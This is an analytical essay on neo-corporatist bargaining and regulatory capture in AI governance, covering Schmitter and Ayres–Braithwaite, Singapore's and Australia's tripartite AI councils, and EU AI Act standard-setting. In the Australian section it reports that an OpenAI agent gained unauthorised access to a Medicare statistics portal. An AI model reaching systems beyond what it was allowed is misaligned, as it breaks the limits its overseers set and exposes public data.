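# Neo-corporatism and AI governance: bargaining between AI companies, unions and the state, and the risk of regulatory capture

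## What neo-corporatism is, and how bargaining can turn into capture

Neo-corporatism is a form of policy-making in which a few recognised associations, chiefly national federations of employers and of trade unions, bargain with a democratic state and then help carry out what they agree. Political scientists took up the term in the 1970s to describe Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands and several other West European democracies, where union and employers' leaders settled wages, and often pensions and training, in talks with ministers. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism*, point out that the "corporations" in the word are associations standing between the state and a group of firms or workers who might otherwise compete with one another, not companies.

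Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have some of the same reasons to bargain. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, know things about those models that officials do not, and unions speak for workers whose jobs the models change. Singapore and Australia have already brought government, employers and unions together in AI councils. But working closely with companies carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation towards its own interest instead of the public's. Few writers on AI call any of this "corporatism". The concept comes from another field, so anyone who applies it to an AI council or a standards committee needs to check feature by feature whether it fits.

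### Schmitter's definition

*Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) gives the definition of corporatism that later writers quote most often. Philippe Schmitter, an American political scientist who had studied Brazil and Portugal, wanted to separate the word from its fascist past and use it to describe something observable, the way organised interests connect with the state. In a corporatist system, a limited number of associations represent society by economic function, with a single association for each category, such as metalworkers or farmers. Membership is compulsory, in law or in practice, and the associations do not compete. Each has a hierarchy from local branches up to a peak association, a national body that represents many member unions or employers' groups. The state recognises or licenses the associations, and sometimes creates them. It grants each a monopoly on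 representing its category, and in exchange each accepts some controls on how it picks its leaders and what it demands.

Schmitter meant this as an alternative to pluralism, then the dominant theory of interest groups in American political science. Under pluralism, any number of voluntary groups form, decide what to represent, overlap, and compete for members and influence. The state neither licenses nor subsidises them, and none has a monopoly on representation. Both models assume that organised groups, permanent staffs and technical expertise matter more and more in modern politics, but they differ over who may represent whom and on what terms.

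The definition leaves open how each feature came about, and Schmitter used that gap to separate two subtypes.

| Feature | Societal corporatism | State corporatism |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number | Existing associations agree among themselves, sometimes to shut out newcomers | Government restricts the number |
| Single association per category | Rivals merge or lose out | Government eliminates rivals |
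| Compulsory membership | Social pressure, automatic dues, or services that members need | Labour code or decree |
| No competition | Voluntary treaties, or entrenched leaders | Constant state arbitration and repression |
| Hierarchy | Associations grow and centralise | Government orders centralisation |
| Division by function | Associations agree on their territories | Government draws the occupational categories |
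| State recognition | Officials concede it under pressure from below | Officials grant it as a condition of existing |
| Monopoly | The association wins it | The state hands it over |
| Controls on leaders and demands | Both sides consent | The state imposes them |

Societal corporatism appeared in countries with open elections, competing parties and coalition governments. Schmitter's best examples were Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark, where established pluralist systems had slowly decayed as governments took on more economic tasks and looked for organised partners. State corporatism appeared in authoritarian regimes such as Salazar's Portugal, Franco's Spain and Fascist Italy, which broke up pluralist systems that were still new to silence workers' demands. Neo-corporatism is societal corporatism as it developed in post-war democracies.

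Schmitter offered the definition as an ideal type, so no country has to match all nine features. This makes democratic cases hard to classify. In *Pluralistic Corporatisms and Corporate Pluralism*, Jordan (1984) argued that societal corporatism, being voluntary and bargained, is very hard to tell apart from a pluralism in which some groups have regular, closed dealings with a ministry. He also complained that corporatist writers could not agree whether the state directs the associations or the associations direct the state. The objection is fair, especially for AI, where almost any advisory committee could be called corporatist. Twenty invited organisations giving their views to a minister do not make a corporatist system in Schmitter's sense, because none of them holds a monopoly and none has accepted any control in return.

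### Lehmbruch and policy by negotiation

Gerhard Lehmbruch, a German political scientist, was more interested in how policy gets made than in how groups organise. *Liberal Corporatism and Party Government* (Lehmbruch, 2003, first published in 1977) starts from the long history of corporatist ideas as a criticism of parliaments and parties. Some earlier theorists had wanted to replace parliament with a chamber of estates, and others to set one beside it. Liberal corporatism, as he called it, did neither. *Parteiensystem und Interessenverbände in der Politikentwicklung* (Lehmbruch, 1979) describes it as a set of networks that specialise in particular fields of policy and link large organisations, above all the peak associations of capital and labour. A country could run its wage policy through such networks and leave its schools to party politics.

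Lehmbruch thought that linked associations could provide the fast adjustment and wide agreement that wage and price policy needs better than parties could. Party organisations work out their programmes slowly, in bodies that meet only occasionally, while elections draw their attention to quick results. Associations, however, need a higher level of agreement, because they can't settle the matter by majority vote.

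One of Lehmbruch's examples resembles the problems of governing a new technology. In the 1970s, West German leaders took decisions on nuclear energy to an informal "Nuclear Council" of the chancellor, other ministers, state governments, the energy industry and the unions. Nuclear waste made some of these decisions practically irreversible, so they were poorly suited to an electoral timetable. Lehmbruch called the council a cartel of elites and a provisional makeshift. He also insisted that liberal corporatism depends on political parties and does not replace them. In Finland, a governing coalition had to secure the associations' compromise and turn it into policy, while in Italy a similar union strategy kept failing because the party system was weak.

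Later writers call this kind of policy-making concertation: the state negotiates policy with peak associations, which then help to carry it out.

### What each side gives

According to Schmitter, a state that tries to steer an economy needs expertise, specialised information, opinions already combined into a single position, a partner able to make a contract, and the legitimacy that comes from letting people take part. Streeck and Kenworthy describe how governments obtain these things.

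1. The state recognises an association as the voice of a group. It may refuse to talk to smaller bodies, or help the chosen one with money and recruitment.
2. Recognition strengthens the leaders against their own members. A member who leaves for a rival loses effective representation, and leaders no longer have to outbid competitors with more militant demands.
3. The leaders use this freedom to moderate what they ask for, to listen to their technical staff, and to give something up now for a reward later that no court would enforce.
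4. The association brings the state information, restraint and its members' compliance.
5. The state pays, with concessions to the members and with a lasting role in policy for the association.

Wage policy in the 1970s was the standard example. Governments' commitment to full employment had given unions great bargaining power, and prices would rise if unions used all of it. Where ministers could not fix wages by law, they offered tax relief for low earners, better pensions, job programmes and stronger workplace rights in exchange for wage restraint.

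The economist Mancur Olson argued that a large, inclusive association, such as a union, has reason to limit its demands because its members bear much of the damage those demands cause. Suppose a wage rise brings a union's members 20 and costs society 100 in higher prices and lost jobs. If the members make up a tenth of society, they bear 10 of that cost and still come out ahead. If they make up half, they bear 50 and do better to drop the demand. Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s found lower unemployment or inflation where wage bargaining was centralised or coordinated, though Streeck and Kenworthy observe that only a handful checked whether wage restraint was the cause. Olson's reasoning also covers only harm to an association's own members. An association of every frontier lab in a country would include the whole industry and still have little reason to consider harms to everyone else.

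The exchange breaks down when a party cannot bind the people it speaks for. Unions often promised wage moderation but failed to deliver it because their members rebelled. Others kept their word, lost their members' confidence and had to withdraw. Britain, with its fragmented and adversarial unions, found concertation hard to copy. The exchange also breaks down when a party can leave. As capital became more mobile, firms depended less on any one country's institutions. Large transnational companies became able to pursue their interests outside employers' associations, and an agreement that one company signs for itself does not bind its competitors.

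These weaknesses help explain the uneven history since. In the early 1980s the American and British governments brought inflation down without the unions' cooperation. This caused high unemployment, but the governments survived politically. Sweden's centralised wage bargaining collapsed in the same decade. Then, in the 1990s, governments preparing for the European single currency went back to the unions for help with wages and social security reform, and the Netherlands, Ireland, Finland, Italy and others made or renewed national pacts. Whether a country's unions had a corporatist structure seemed to make little difference to these pacts, which is odd for the theory. In 2005, Streeck and Kenworthy doubted that the revival would last as the nation-state weakened.

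### Warnings from within the theory

Schmitter listed the processes that kept corporatist systems going. They included taking issues off the agenda before conflict could start, co-opting leaders, dividing policy into sealed compartments, giving insiders permanent access, the "deliberate narrowing and encapsulation of 'relevant publics'", and finally a "cartel of anxiety" among the few people at the top of each hierarchy. The list comes from his research on authoritarian systems and also includes physical repression. He used it to explain why those systems lasted, not to warn democracies. But several of these processes can also happen in a democracy. A government can co-opt a critic by offering them a seat, and a council can narrow the relevant public by fixing its membership.

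Leo Panitch, a Canadian political scientist who studied British incomes policy, raised a different objection in the 1970s, arguing that corporatist deals restrain workers. Union leaders who enter them agree to hold down their own members' wages in the name of a national interest, while employers keep control over investment. On this view, the three partners only appear equal, and the revolts of union members were a sensible response to an unequal bargain. The record partly supports Panitch. Governments did want wage restraint from the unions, but workers got something in return. According to Streeck and Kenworthy, most research links corporatist wage-setting to smaller pay differences, and there is also evidence that it went with more redistribution by government. Whether a particular deal was worth making depends on what employers gave up, which is easily left vague when the union promises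 a specific figure and the employer only states an intention.

### Capture, and a watchdog with powers

While Panitch worried that the bargain would tame the unions, the theory of capture is about it taming the regulator. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that regulators and firms cooperate best when they meet repeatedly and know each other well, but that these conditions also encourage capture and corruption. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that those that regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited from that industry were less inclined to prosecute. This pattern is equally consistent with healthy cooperation and with capture. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, reduce both.

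In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, capture is a matter of degree. A captured agency counts the firm's gains and losses as partly its own. For example, an agency might gain 1 from punishing a firm that cheats, while the firm loses 4. If the agency gives the firm's interest a weight of one tenth and its own nine tenths, it still punishes, because 0.9 is more than 0.4. It stops once the firm's weight passes one fifth. Ayres and Braithwaite hold that some capture is beneficial, because the same sympathy makes an agency less likely to harass a firm that complies, but capture is harmful when it shields firms that break the rules.

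Their remedy is to add a third player, a public interest group, with three powers:

- It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm make deals.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite call this "tripartism". The term can be confusing, because in labour relations a tripartite body involves government, employers and unions. Their third player may be a union when the subject is safety at work, but it may also be an environmental group or a trade association whose members buy from the regulated industry.

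A watchdog can itself be captured, and so can any second watchdog set over it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the watchdog's seat to be contestable, with rival groups competing for it and would-be leaders within each group ready to accuse the incumbent of having sold out. They take the idea from economics, where the threat of a new entrant can hold prices down even if only a few firms are selling. The 1991 article gives an example from one author's time at an Australian consumer federation, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 technical standards committees at once. The federation sometimes declined a place "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that the committee knew it might still join.

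Suppose, with invented numbers, that lax enforcement is worth 10 to a firm and winning over the regulator costs 6. Capture then leaves the firm 4 ahead. The 6 need not be a bribe; studies of capture in AI policy describe subtler means, such as setting the agenda and controlling information. Now add an independent watchdog with the three powers. The firm must win over both, because a watchdog that can read the files and go to court can undo a lenient deal. If the watchdog also costs 6, the total is 12 and the firm loses 2. But if the watchdog relies on the firm for its funding, or on the regulator for its seat, it might cost only 2 to win over. The total is then 8, and the firm gains 2.

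With these figures, a watchdog protects the public only if winning it over costs the firm more than 4. Contestability can make up for a lower cost. If a rival exposes and replaces the compromised watchdog, the firm must win over the successor too, and at 2 each the two payments use up its profit. Higher stakes weaken this protection. If lax enforcement were worth 20, the firm would still profit after paying two watchdogs 6 each.

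Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical, and critics have doubted it. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence, so giving these groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. The 1991 article reports two proposals that would take the choice of group away from the regulator and the firm. Parties could name their preferred groups in election programmes, or every citizen could receive a voucher to assign to a group.

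Corporatism thus depends on secure representatives, while protection against capture depends on being able to replace them. A corporatist association can get its members to keep to a deal because it has no rivals and its leaders are secure. Those same qualities make it worth capturing, and hard to replace once captured. Ayres and Braithwaite say explicitly that contestable seats do not fit Schmitter's definition of corporatism. They suggest a compromise in which each interest has one representative but competition for the place is open. However, a leader who may be gone next year is a weaker partner for a ten-year commitment. Any bargain over AI has to settle how far to trade security for open competition, and four questions show how a particular bargain has done so.

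- Who has a seat? The answer includes the groups that the arrangement affects and leaves outside.
- Who chose them? A representative whom members elected has different loyalties from one whom a minister or a company invited.
- What binds the parties? An association may or may not be able to commit its members, a firm may be free to walk away, and a state may or may not be ready to legislate if the talks fail.
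- Who can contest the result? Someone outside the deal needs the information to judge it, and then a court, a vote or a rival candidacy through which to overturn it.

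## Singapore and Australia: AI councils of government, employers and unions

On 29 April 2026, two governments brought unions and employers into their plans for AI. In Singapore, the manpower minister and the heads of the national union and employers' federations announced a Tripartite Jobs Council. In Australia, the employment minister chaired the first meeting of an AI Employment and Workplaces Forum. Both governments call this tripartism, but the two bodies differ in how corporatist they are in Schmitter's sense.

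### Singapore's Tripartite Jobs Council

The council's three partners are the Ministry of Manpower (MOM), the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) and the Singapore National Employers Federation (SNEF). The ministry's *MOM, NTUC, SNEF to Form Tripartite Jobs Council* credits NTUC with the initiative and lists three tasks for the council: helping companies reorganise work as they adopt AI; training workers, with extra help for those most at risk of losing their jobs; and making the public more aware of AI and the available schemes.

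The jobs council is also meant to complement the National AI Council, which the prime minister chairs. The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, said in his *Plenary Speech at 114th International Labour Conference* that a key priority of the National AI Council is to spread AI across the economy, especially among small and medium-sized firms. *Tripartite partners announce new jobs council to support workers and businesses* (Ian Tan, 2026) reports that at the April launch the minister cited a survey of 2,560 businesses, about 70 per cent of which had not adopted AI. The partners took this as a reason to reach out to those firms. So the three partners agreed from the start that more firms should use AI, and their remaining task was to work out how to prepare people for it.

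Much of the structure already existed. NTUC forms company training committees with individual employers to plan how staff will gain new skills. *Parliament supports motion on 'no jobless growth' amid AI disruption* (Koh and Goh, 2026) reports that more than 3,800 committees have been formed since 2019, benefiting over 300,000 workers. NTUC's secretary-general, Ng Chee Meng, wants to add SNEF as a third partner, and the minister has agreed to explore the idea. The funding also comes from existing programmes. A S$400 million package for workforce transformation includes grants of up to S$150,000 per company for redesigning jobs. As part of this concertation, the government has appointed SNEF an "anchor" partner for the package, so the federation's advisers help employers work out where AI fits and which training their staff need.

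A decision or budget belonging to the council itself is harder to find. In April the partners promised details of its composition and plans "in the coming months". Later news has mostly concerned its members and similar bodies. In October NTUC and the consultancy KPMG launched a programme on AI and the workforce (Ng, 2026, *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce*). In November Singapore formed another tripartite council to look at job redesign and training in healthcare (Yap, 2026, *New tripartite council formed to prepare healthcare workforce for the future*).

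Legal rights fall under a separate review of the Employment Act, the country's main labour law, which the same three partners co-chair, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Tripartite Workgroup Convenes First Meeting to Develop Recommendations*. A company with ten or more employees must currently notify the ministry of a retrenchment within five working days after telling the workers. Ng wants earlier notice, which the workgroup is considering. In a debate in May, Sanjeev Tiwari, a union leader and nominated member of Parliament, went further and proposed that any company whose AI eliminates roles should have to produce a transition plan, with offers of redeployment, funded retraining and a phased timetable. The remit announced for the Jobs Council includes no such duty.

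### How near Singapore comes to state corporatism

Formally, Singapore fits Schmitter's definition better than most democracies do. One federation represents labour and another represents employers, and the state recognises both and gives them public work. But NTUC's independence is in doubt, because the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959, helped to found it in 1961 and still shares leaders with it. *Fighting for Singaporean workers* (2026), an article in the party's magazine Petir, celebrates the "Labour MPs" who hold office in NTUC and speak for it in Parliament. Ng is one of them. Two of NTUC's deputy secretaries-general, Desmond Choo and Desmond Tan, are also ministers of state in the government that NTUC negotiates with.

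Defenders say this closeness gets results. Melvin Yong, an NTUC assistant secretary-general, credits policies such as the Progressive Wage Model, which sets rising wage floors in low-paid sectors, with strong gains for lower-income workers over the past decade, though he also warned that median wages had begun to pull ahead of theirs again. Tan See Leng told Parliament that AI has become a "tug of war" between workers and businesses in many countries, but that this need not happen in Singapore. Another MP, Sharael Taha, said that labour movements abroad often defend existing jobs while whole industries change, whereas Singapore's approach tries to keep workers employable.

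The case against starts from Panitch's complaint that corporatist deals restrain workers, which has more force when a union leader is also a minister. A small example came up in the May debate, when Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP from the Workers' Party, asked the government to offer free premium AI tools to all Singaporeans without tying them to courses or union membership. NTUC members can claim subsidies for selected AI tools from their federation, and people who take approved courses get six months of free access. Tan replied that tying subsidies to training helps to reach people who are serious about learning. As Koh and Goh report it, that answer did not address the link to union membership. Helping a chosen association recruit members is one of the things a state can offer in a corporatist exchange.

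In the same debate, the government responded differently to demands from inside and outside the partnership. Opposition members proposed redundancy insurance for all displaced workers and a yearly AI dividend of S$500 for every adult citizen, and Tan rejected both. Ng made the narrower request that the income ceiling for retrenched workers to receive temporary support be raised from S$5,000 a month to closer to the median for professionals and managers, about S$7,600. Tan promised to study it, and Parliament then passed Ng's motion unanimously. One would expect this outcome if the party keeps the union's demands within limits, but also if NTUC's leaders are simply good at judging what they can get. Seeing NTUC pursue a demand after the government had refused it would help distinguish the two explanations, but that did not happen in the May debate.

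The overlap between Singapore's ruling party and its union leadership puts the country closer to state corporatism than to Sweden or Austria, whose unions could take their members out of a deal. Singapore differs from Salazar's Portugal in that opposition parties win seats and publicly attack the government's AI policy. A government considering copying the Jobs Council would need to ask how much the council's smooth running depends on the overlap between party and union leaders.

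### Australia's forum, and no veto

Australia's unions also have close ties to the governing Labor Party, but the dispute over AI there has been open. In July 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the country's peak union body, called for a law requiring employers to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing AI (*Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*, 2025). Each agreement would include guarantees on job security, retraining, transparency and privacy. A national AI Act and a new regulator would support this requirement, and employers without an agreement would lose access to government contracts and research incentives.

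Australia's forum of April 2026 offers much less. The Australian Government's *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* lists the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, as chair, with eleven members. They include the ACTU's secretary, Sally McManus, its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, and the chief executives of the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Group and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. HCAMag's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* reports that the forum will meet at least three times a year. Unions had asked for six months' notice of AI-related job cuts and for stronger duties to consult. *Government, unions, employers to collaborate on AI through new forum* (Hollingworth, 2026) quotes Rishworth telling a business audience that tripartism "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto".

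The members have no veto, so their influence comes from seeing documents early and helping to write them. Rishworth, in *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*, said that the forum was developing best-practice guidance on adopting AI at work, starting with trust. Such guidance is not binding. Members gain more from early access to a government review of whether employment and safety laws can cope with AI, including its effects on surveillance, redundancy and the pace of work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, released under freedom of information law, shows that officials planned to consult the tripartite members before publishing. Unions and employers can therefore both influence the government's assessment before it becomes public.

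### The agreement between Microsoft and the ACTU

On 15 January 2026, three months before the forum met, the ACTU signed its own framework agreement with Microsoft Australia. By Microsoft's account, the company will run learning sessions for union leaders and workers, develop AI training with the ACTU's institute, and open channels for workers to comment on how it designs and deploys AI systems. The agreement also affirms the rights of workplace union delegates. The ACTU will join in this work and look with Microsoft for "areas of mutual interest" in public policy and skills. The two plan pilots in priority sectors.

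Microsoft and the ACTU have promised to consult in good faith if a dispute arises. Microsoft describes their agreement as a statement of shared intent, and Dudley-Nicholson's *Unions reach deal with tech giant on AI and workers* reports that it is not legally binding. The agreement came a month after the government's National AI Plan, which had ruled out dedicated laws for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. As no such laws seemed likely, a voluntary deal may have been the best the ACTU could get.

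*Australian unions strike deal with Microsoft to oversee AI transformation*, on the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, is the sharpest attack on the deal. It treats the deal as a pledge by union leaders to suppress workers' opposition to AI. It objects that the agreement doesn't limit job cuts, that Microsoft will train union officials to present AI as inevitable, and that the company keeps every decision about where to automate. It also calls the unions of the 1980s "increasingly corporatist", a term writers on AI rarely use, and means it as an insult. It urges workers to form committees independent of the unions.

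Mitchell answered that workers had repeatedly complained of employers introducing AI without listening to them, and that workers could benefit from AI only if they were central to the process. In November 2026 the ACTU was still demanding legislation and heavy penalties, and it said that large AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It is therefore unlikely that the federation had agreed to keep its members quiet. The website also points to the tens of thousands of jobs that Microsoft cut after it signed a partnership with the American union federation AFL-CIO and other deals with US unions. But these agreements may not have caused the cuts, since many technology companies without one also cut jobs in the same years.

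Two of the criticisms still hold. The agreement gives the ACTU no means of stopping a redundancy, and a watchdog that learns about a technology from the firm selling it may come to share that firm's view of what is possible. The ACTU could reduce that risk by also paying for independent technical advice.

### What a union federation can deliver

Australia has made a stronger bargain before. Under the Prices and Incomes Accord of 1983, the ACTU agreed with the Labor Party to moderate wage claims. In return, the incoming Labor government offered tax and welfare measures, including Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The two sides renegotiated the Accord several times before Labor lost office in 1996. Employers did not sign it, but it was much closer to the exchange that Streeck and Kenworthy describe than anything in the AI forum, because the unions offered a substantial concession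 and could mostly deliver it. In a harsh version of Panitch's argument, the World Socialist Web Site says the Accord led to four decades of lost jobs and lower wages, enforced by the unions.

About half of Australian employees belonged to a union when the Accord began, compared with about 13 per cent in August 2024, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The ACTU's reach is wider than its membership because the enterprise agreements that unions negotiate at each workplace also cover employees who never joined. But the ACTU can no longer offer a government wage restraint across the whole economy, and it is unclear what it would restrain in a bargain over AI. Companies can install AI without a comparable promise from workers, although Rishworth argues that distrustful workers will resist it and so reduce the productivity gains.

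*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization by Virginia Doellgast and colleagues, compares negotiations over AI at work in different countries and gives some idea of what might compensate for that weakness. Workers got better results where employers could not easily leave the negotiation and where workers' collective voice had support. Case studies cannot show how much each condition contributes, since strong unions and strong labour laws tend to occur together. Still, the finding suggests paying more attention to what happens to an employer who ignores a council than to whether the council exists.

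An Australian example supports the same conclusion. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it was replacing some workers with AI. It reversed the decision the next month, after a public backlash and a hearing at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The bank could not opt out of the tribunal, whereas Microsoft can leave its framework agreement and employers can ignore the forum's guidance. Singapore's scheme relies on incentives instead. A company that takes a job redesign grant has a reason to cooperate, but one that does not want the money faces no penalty under the announced scheme.

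In both countries, peak associations hold the seats, and people outside them, such as freelancers or the unemployed, depend on the associations to represent their interests. The countries differ in who chooses the representatives. Rishworth picked which organisations to invite, but the ACTU and the employers' groups choose their own leaders, while in Singapore some of the union's leaders also owe office to the prime minister.

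In both countries, it is difficult to challenge what a council does. Singapore's opposition can criticise the partners in Parliament but lacks the votes to overrule them. The Australian Government's directory lists Australia's forum as a non-statutory advisory body and gives every member the same end date, 31 December 2099. The date is presumably a placeholder, but it leaves rival groups with no set time to compete for a seat. Information is also scarce. Officials released only four of the 31 pages of the minister's brief for the first meeting, removing the rest as irrelevant to the request.

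### Who governs the models

Both councils deal with the use of AI at work. The Jobs Council covers AI adoption, training and support for workers who have to change jobs, and the forum covers the effect of AI on employment. Neither council's remit includes how a frontier lab trains a model, what tests the model must pass, or whether the lab may release it, so a union that wins notice of redundancies through such a council may still have no say over the AI systems that cause them.

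Australia's rules for frontier models are being developed outside the councils of government, employers and unions. In July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese and two of his ministers, Ayres and Charlton, promised mandatory national standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, mainly on data centres' use of power and water and on protection for artists' work. By September, a consultation paper had added safety conditions for training frontier models, including a duty to report incidents (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*).

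Then OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. It had taken three months to tell the government, and did so in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. Ministers ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced six duties for frontier labs operating in Australia:

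- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- report significant incidents to the government quickly
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as the standards change.

A new regulator would enforce them with financial penalties.

None of this is law yet. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, but *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) found that, as of 21 November, the government had published neither a bill nor a schedule of penalties. Some coverage was premature, including So's statement that the government "has established" the regulator. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (Associated Press, 2026) accurately reports that Australia "plans to create" one.

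The forum does not seem to have had a part in this. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) connects the announcement with the review of the Medicare breach, and neither it nor So mentions the forum. An embarrassing security failure by a single company seems to have moved the government further in two months than the forum had in six. The ACTU is more likely to have had some influence, since it had campaigned for a regulator for two years. Its *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* also insists that legal protections be a precondition of training frontier models in Australia. Permission to train would then depend on safeguards, as it does under a licence, but this falls short of a full licensing scheme.

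The planned law also leaves out most of what the unions first asked for. It targets companies that develop the most advanced models, and businesses that merely use AI stay under existing consumer, privacy and safety law. Compulsory AI Implementation Agreements are not among the six duties. According to the ACTU, Qantas said on the day of the announcement that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while speeding up its use of AI.

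Australian unions thus have seats where the rules are voluntary but, so far, no reserved place in the government's drafting of binding rules. OpenAI, whose agent caused the breach, has said it will work with the government on drafting the legislation. The ACTU would need to see the same drafts and technical evidence as OpenAI to notice if a duty became weaker during drafting.

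## The European Union: AI standards written by recognised private bodies

In the European Union (EU), private bodies write AI rules that have legal effect, whereas the AI councils in Singapore and Australia advise governments and support training. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. It states the duties broadly and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

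### From a legal duty to a technical standard

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires a supplier to identify its system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so a standard has to supply steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. In February 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

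1. The Commission requests the standard. Its first AI request, in 2023, named ten subjects, starting with risk management, and it issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act had passed.
2. CEN and CENELEC accept the request and pass it to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), where experts in working groups write a draft.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and later hold a formal vote.
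4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it meets the duties the standard covers.

A company may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is easier and safer. Most suppliers also assess their own high-risk systems, and they will use the standard to do so.

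The definition of "risk" caused problems in drafting standards for risk management. CEN and CENELEC normally give priority to standards from ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations, whose AI standards treat risk as risk to the organisation using them. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert who sat on both the European and the global committee and warned that this definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The Commission agreed that the definition did not match the Act, which addresses risks to people.

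The draft went out for enquiry only in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, still lists it as under development. It may now be approved faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a delayed AI standard can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. A union that spots a weak definition during the enquiry could therefore see the standard take effect before anyone acts on its comment.

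### Private interest government

In 1985 Wolfgang Streeck and Schmitter called arrangements of this kind "private interest government". An association of self-interested members takes on a public task, such as policing quality in its own trade, and the state lends it the authority to do so. As in other corporatist arrangements, the association exchanges expertise and compliance for influence. Streeck and Schmitter thought that goodwill would not sustain this exchange and that the association had to believe the state would regulate directly if it failed.

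AI standard-setting fits the first half of this description well. EU law recognises only three European standards organisations, and the Commission sent its AI request to just two of them, CEN and CENELEC, which gives them a near-monopoly. The presumption of conformity lends them public authority. The Commission also holds a threat over them, because Article 41 of the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate.

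CEN and CENELEC fit the corporatist model poorly on representation, because they do not represent AI companies and cannot discipline them. A company joins a national standards body, usually for a fee, and a multinational can do this in every country where it has an office. Under Schmitter's definition, a single association represents each category, but Microsoft can represent itself in several national delegations at once. No association has promised that companies will follow the standards; they will do so because it is the simplest way to comply with the law.

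### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. Even the Commission officials who use the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and adding others whom posts or conference profiles described as involved.

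| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The first two rows add up to the study's headline figure of 55 per cent for corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had one member, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to support similar positions, and then realising that they all had the same line manager.

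The sample is incomplete. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, and a later estimate is above 1,000. Consultants sell their expertise, so they may well advertise their role more than other members do, although the Observatory saw no reason to think that kinds of member differ in this way. The Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and many of its interviewees were anonymous.

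According to the Commission, however, a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access. The two findings may not conflict, because a self-employed consultant could count as independent in the survey and as a consultancy in the Observatory's table. Without consultancies, the corporate share in that table falls to 38 per cent. The Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients, which would help settle the question.

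The evidence on the national committees is firmer because some of them publish lists of their members. The Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4 per cent of the French places and two of the 89 British ones.

Frontier labs had more direct access to the drafting of the rules for their own models. The Act relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, not on JTC 21's standards. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend.

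### A voice without a vote

EU law guarantees organisations representing workers, consumers, the environment and small businesses a place in standard-setting. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the peak association of Europe's unions, represents workers. The organisations' experts can join working groups, read drafts and argue over wording. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

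None of the four can vote. The national delegations vote, and a committee in each country sets its delegation's position, so a union that loses an argument in Brussels has to persuade the committees in several countries. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of the delegations. They must present the position agreed at home, but a delegate who knows when to abstain or ask a question can still sway a meeting.

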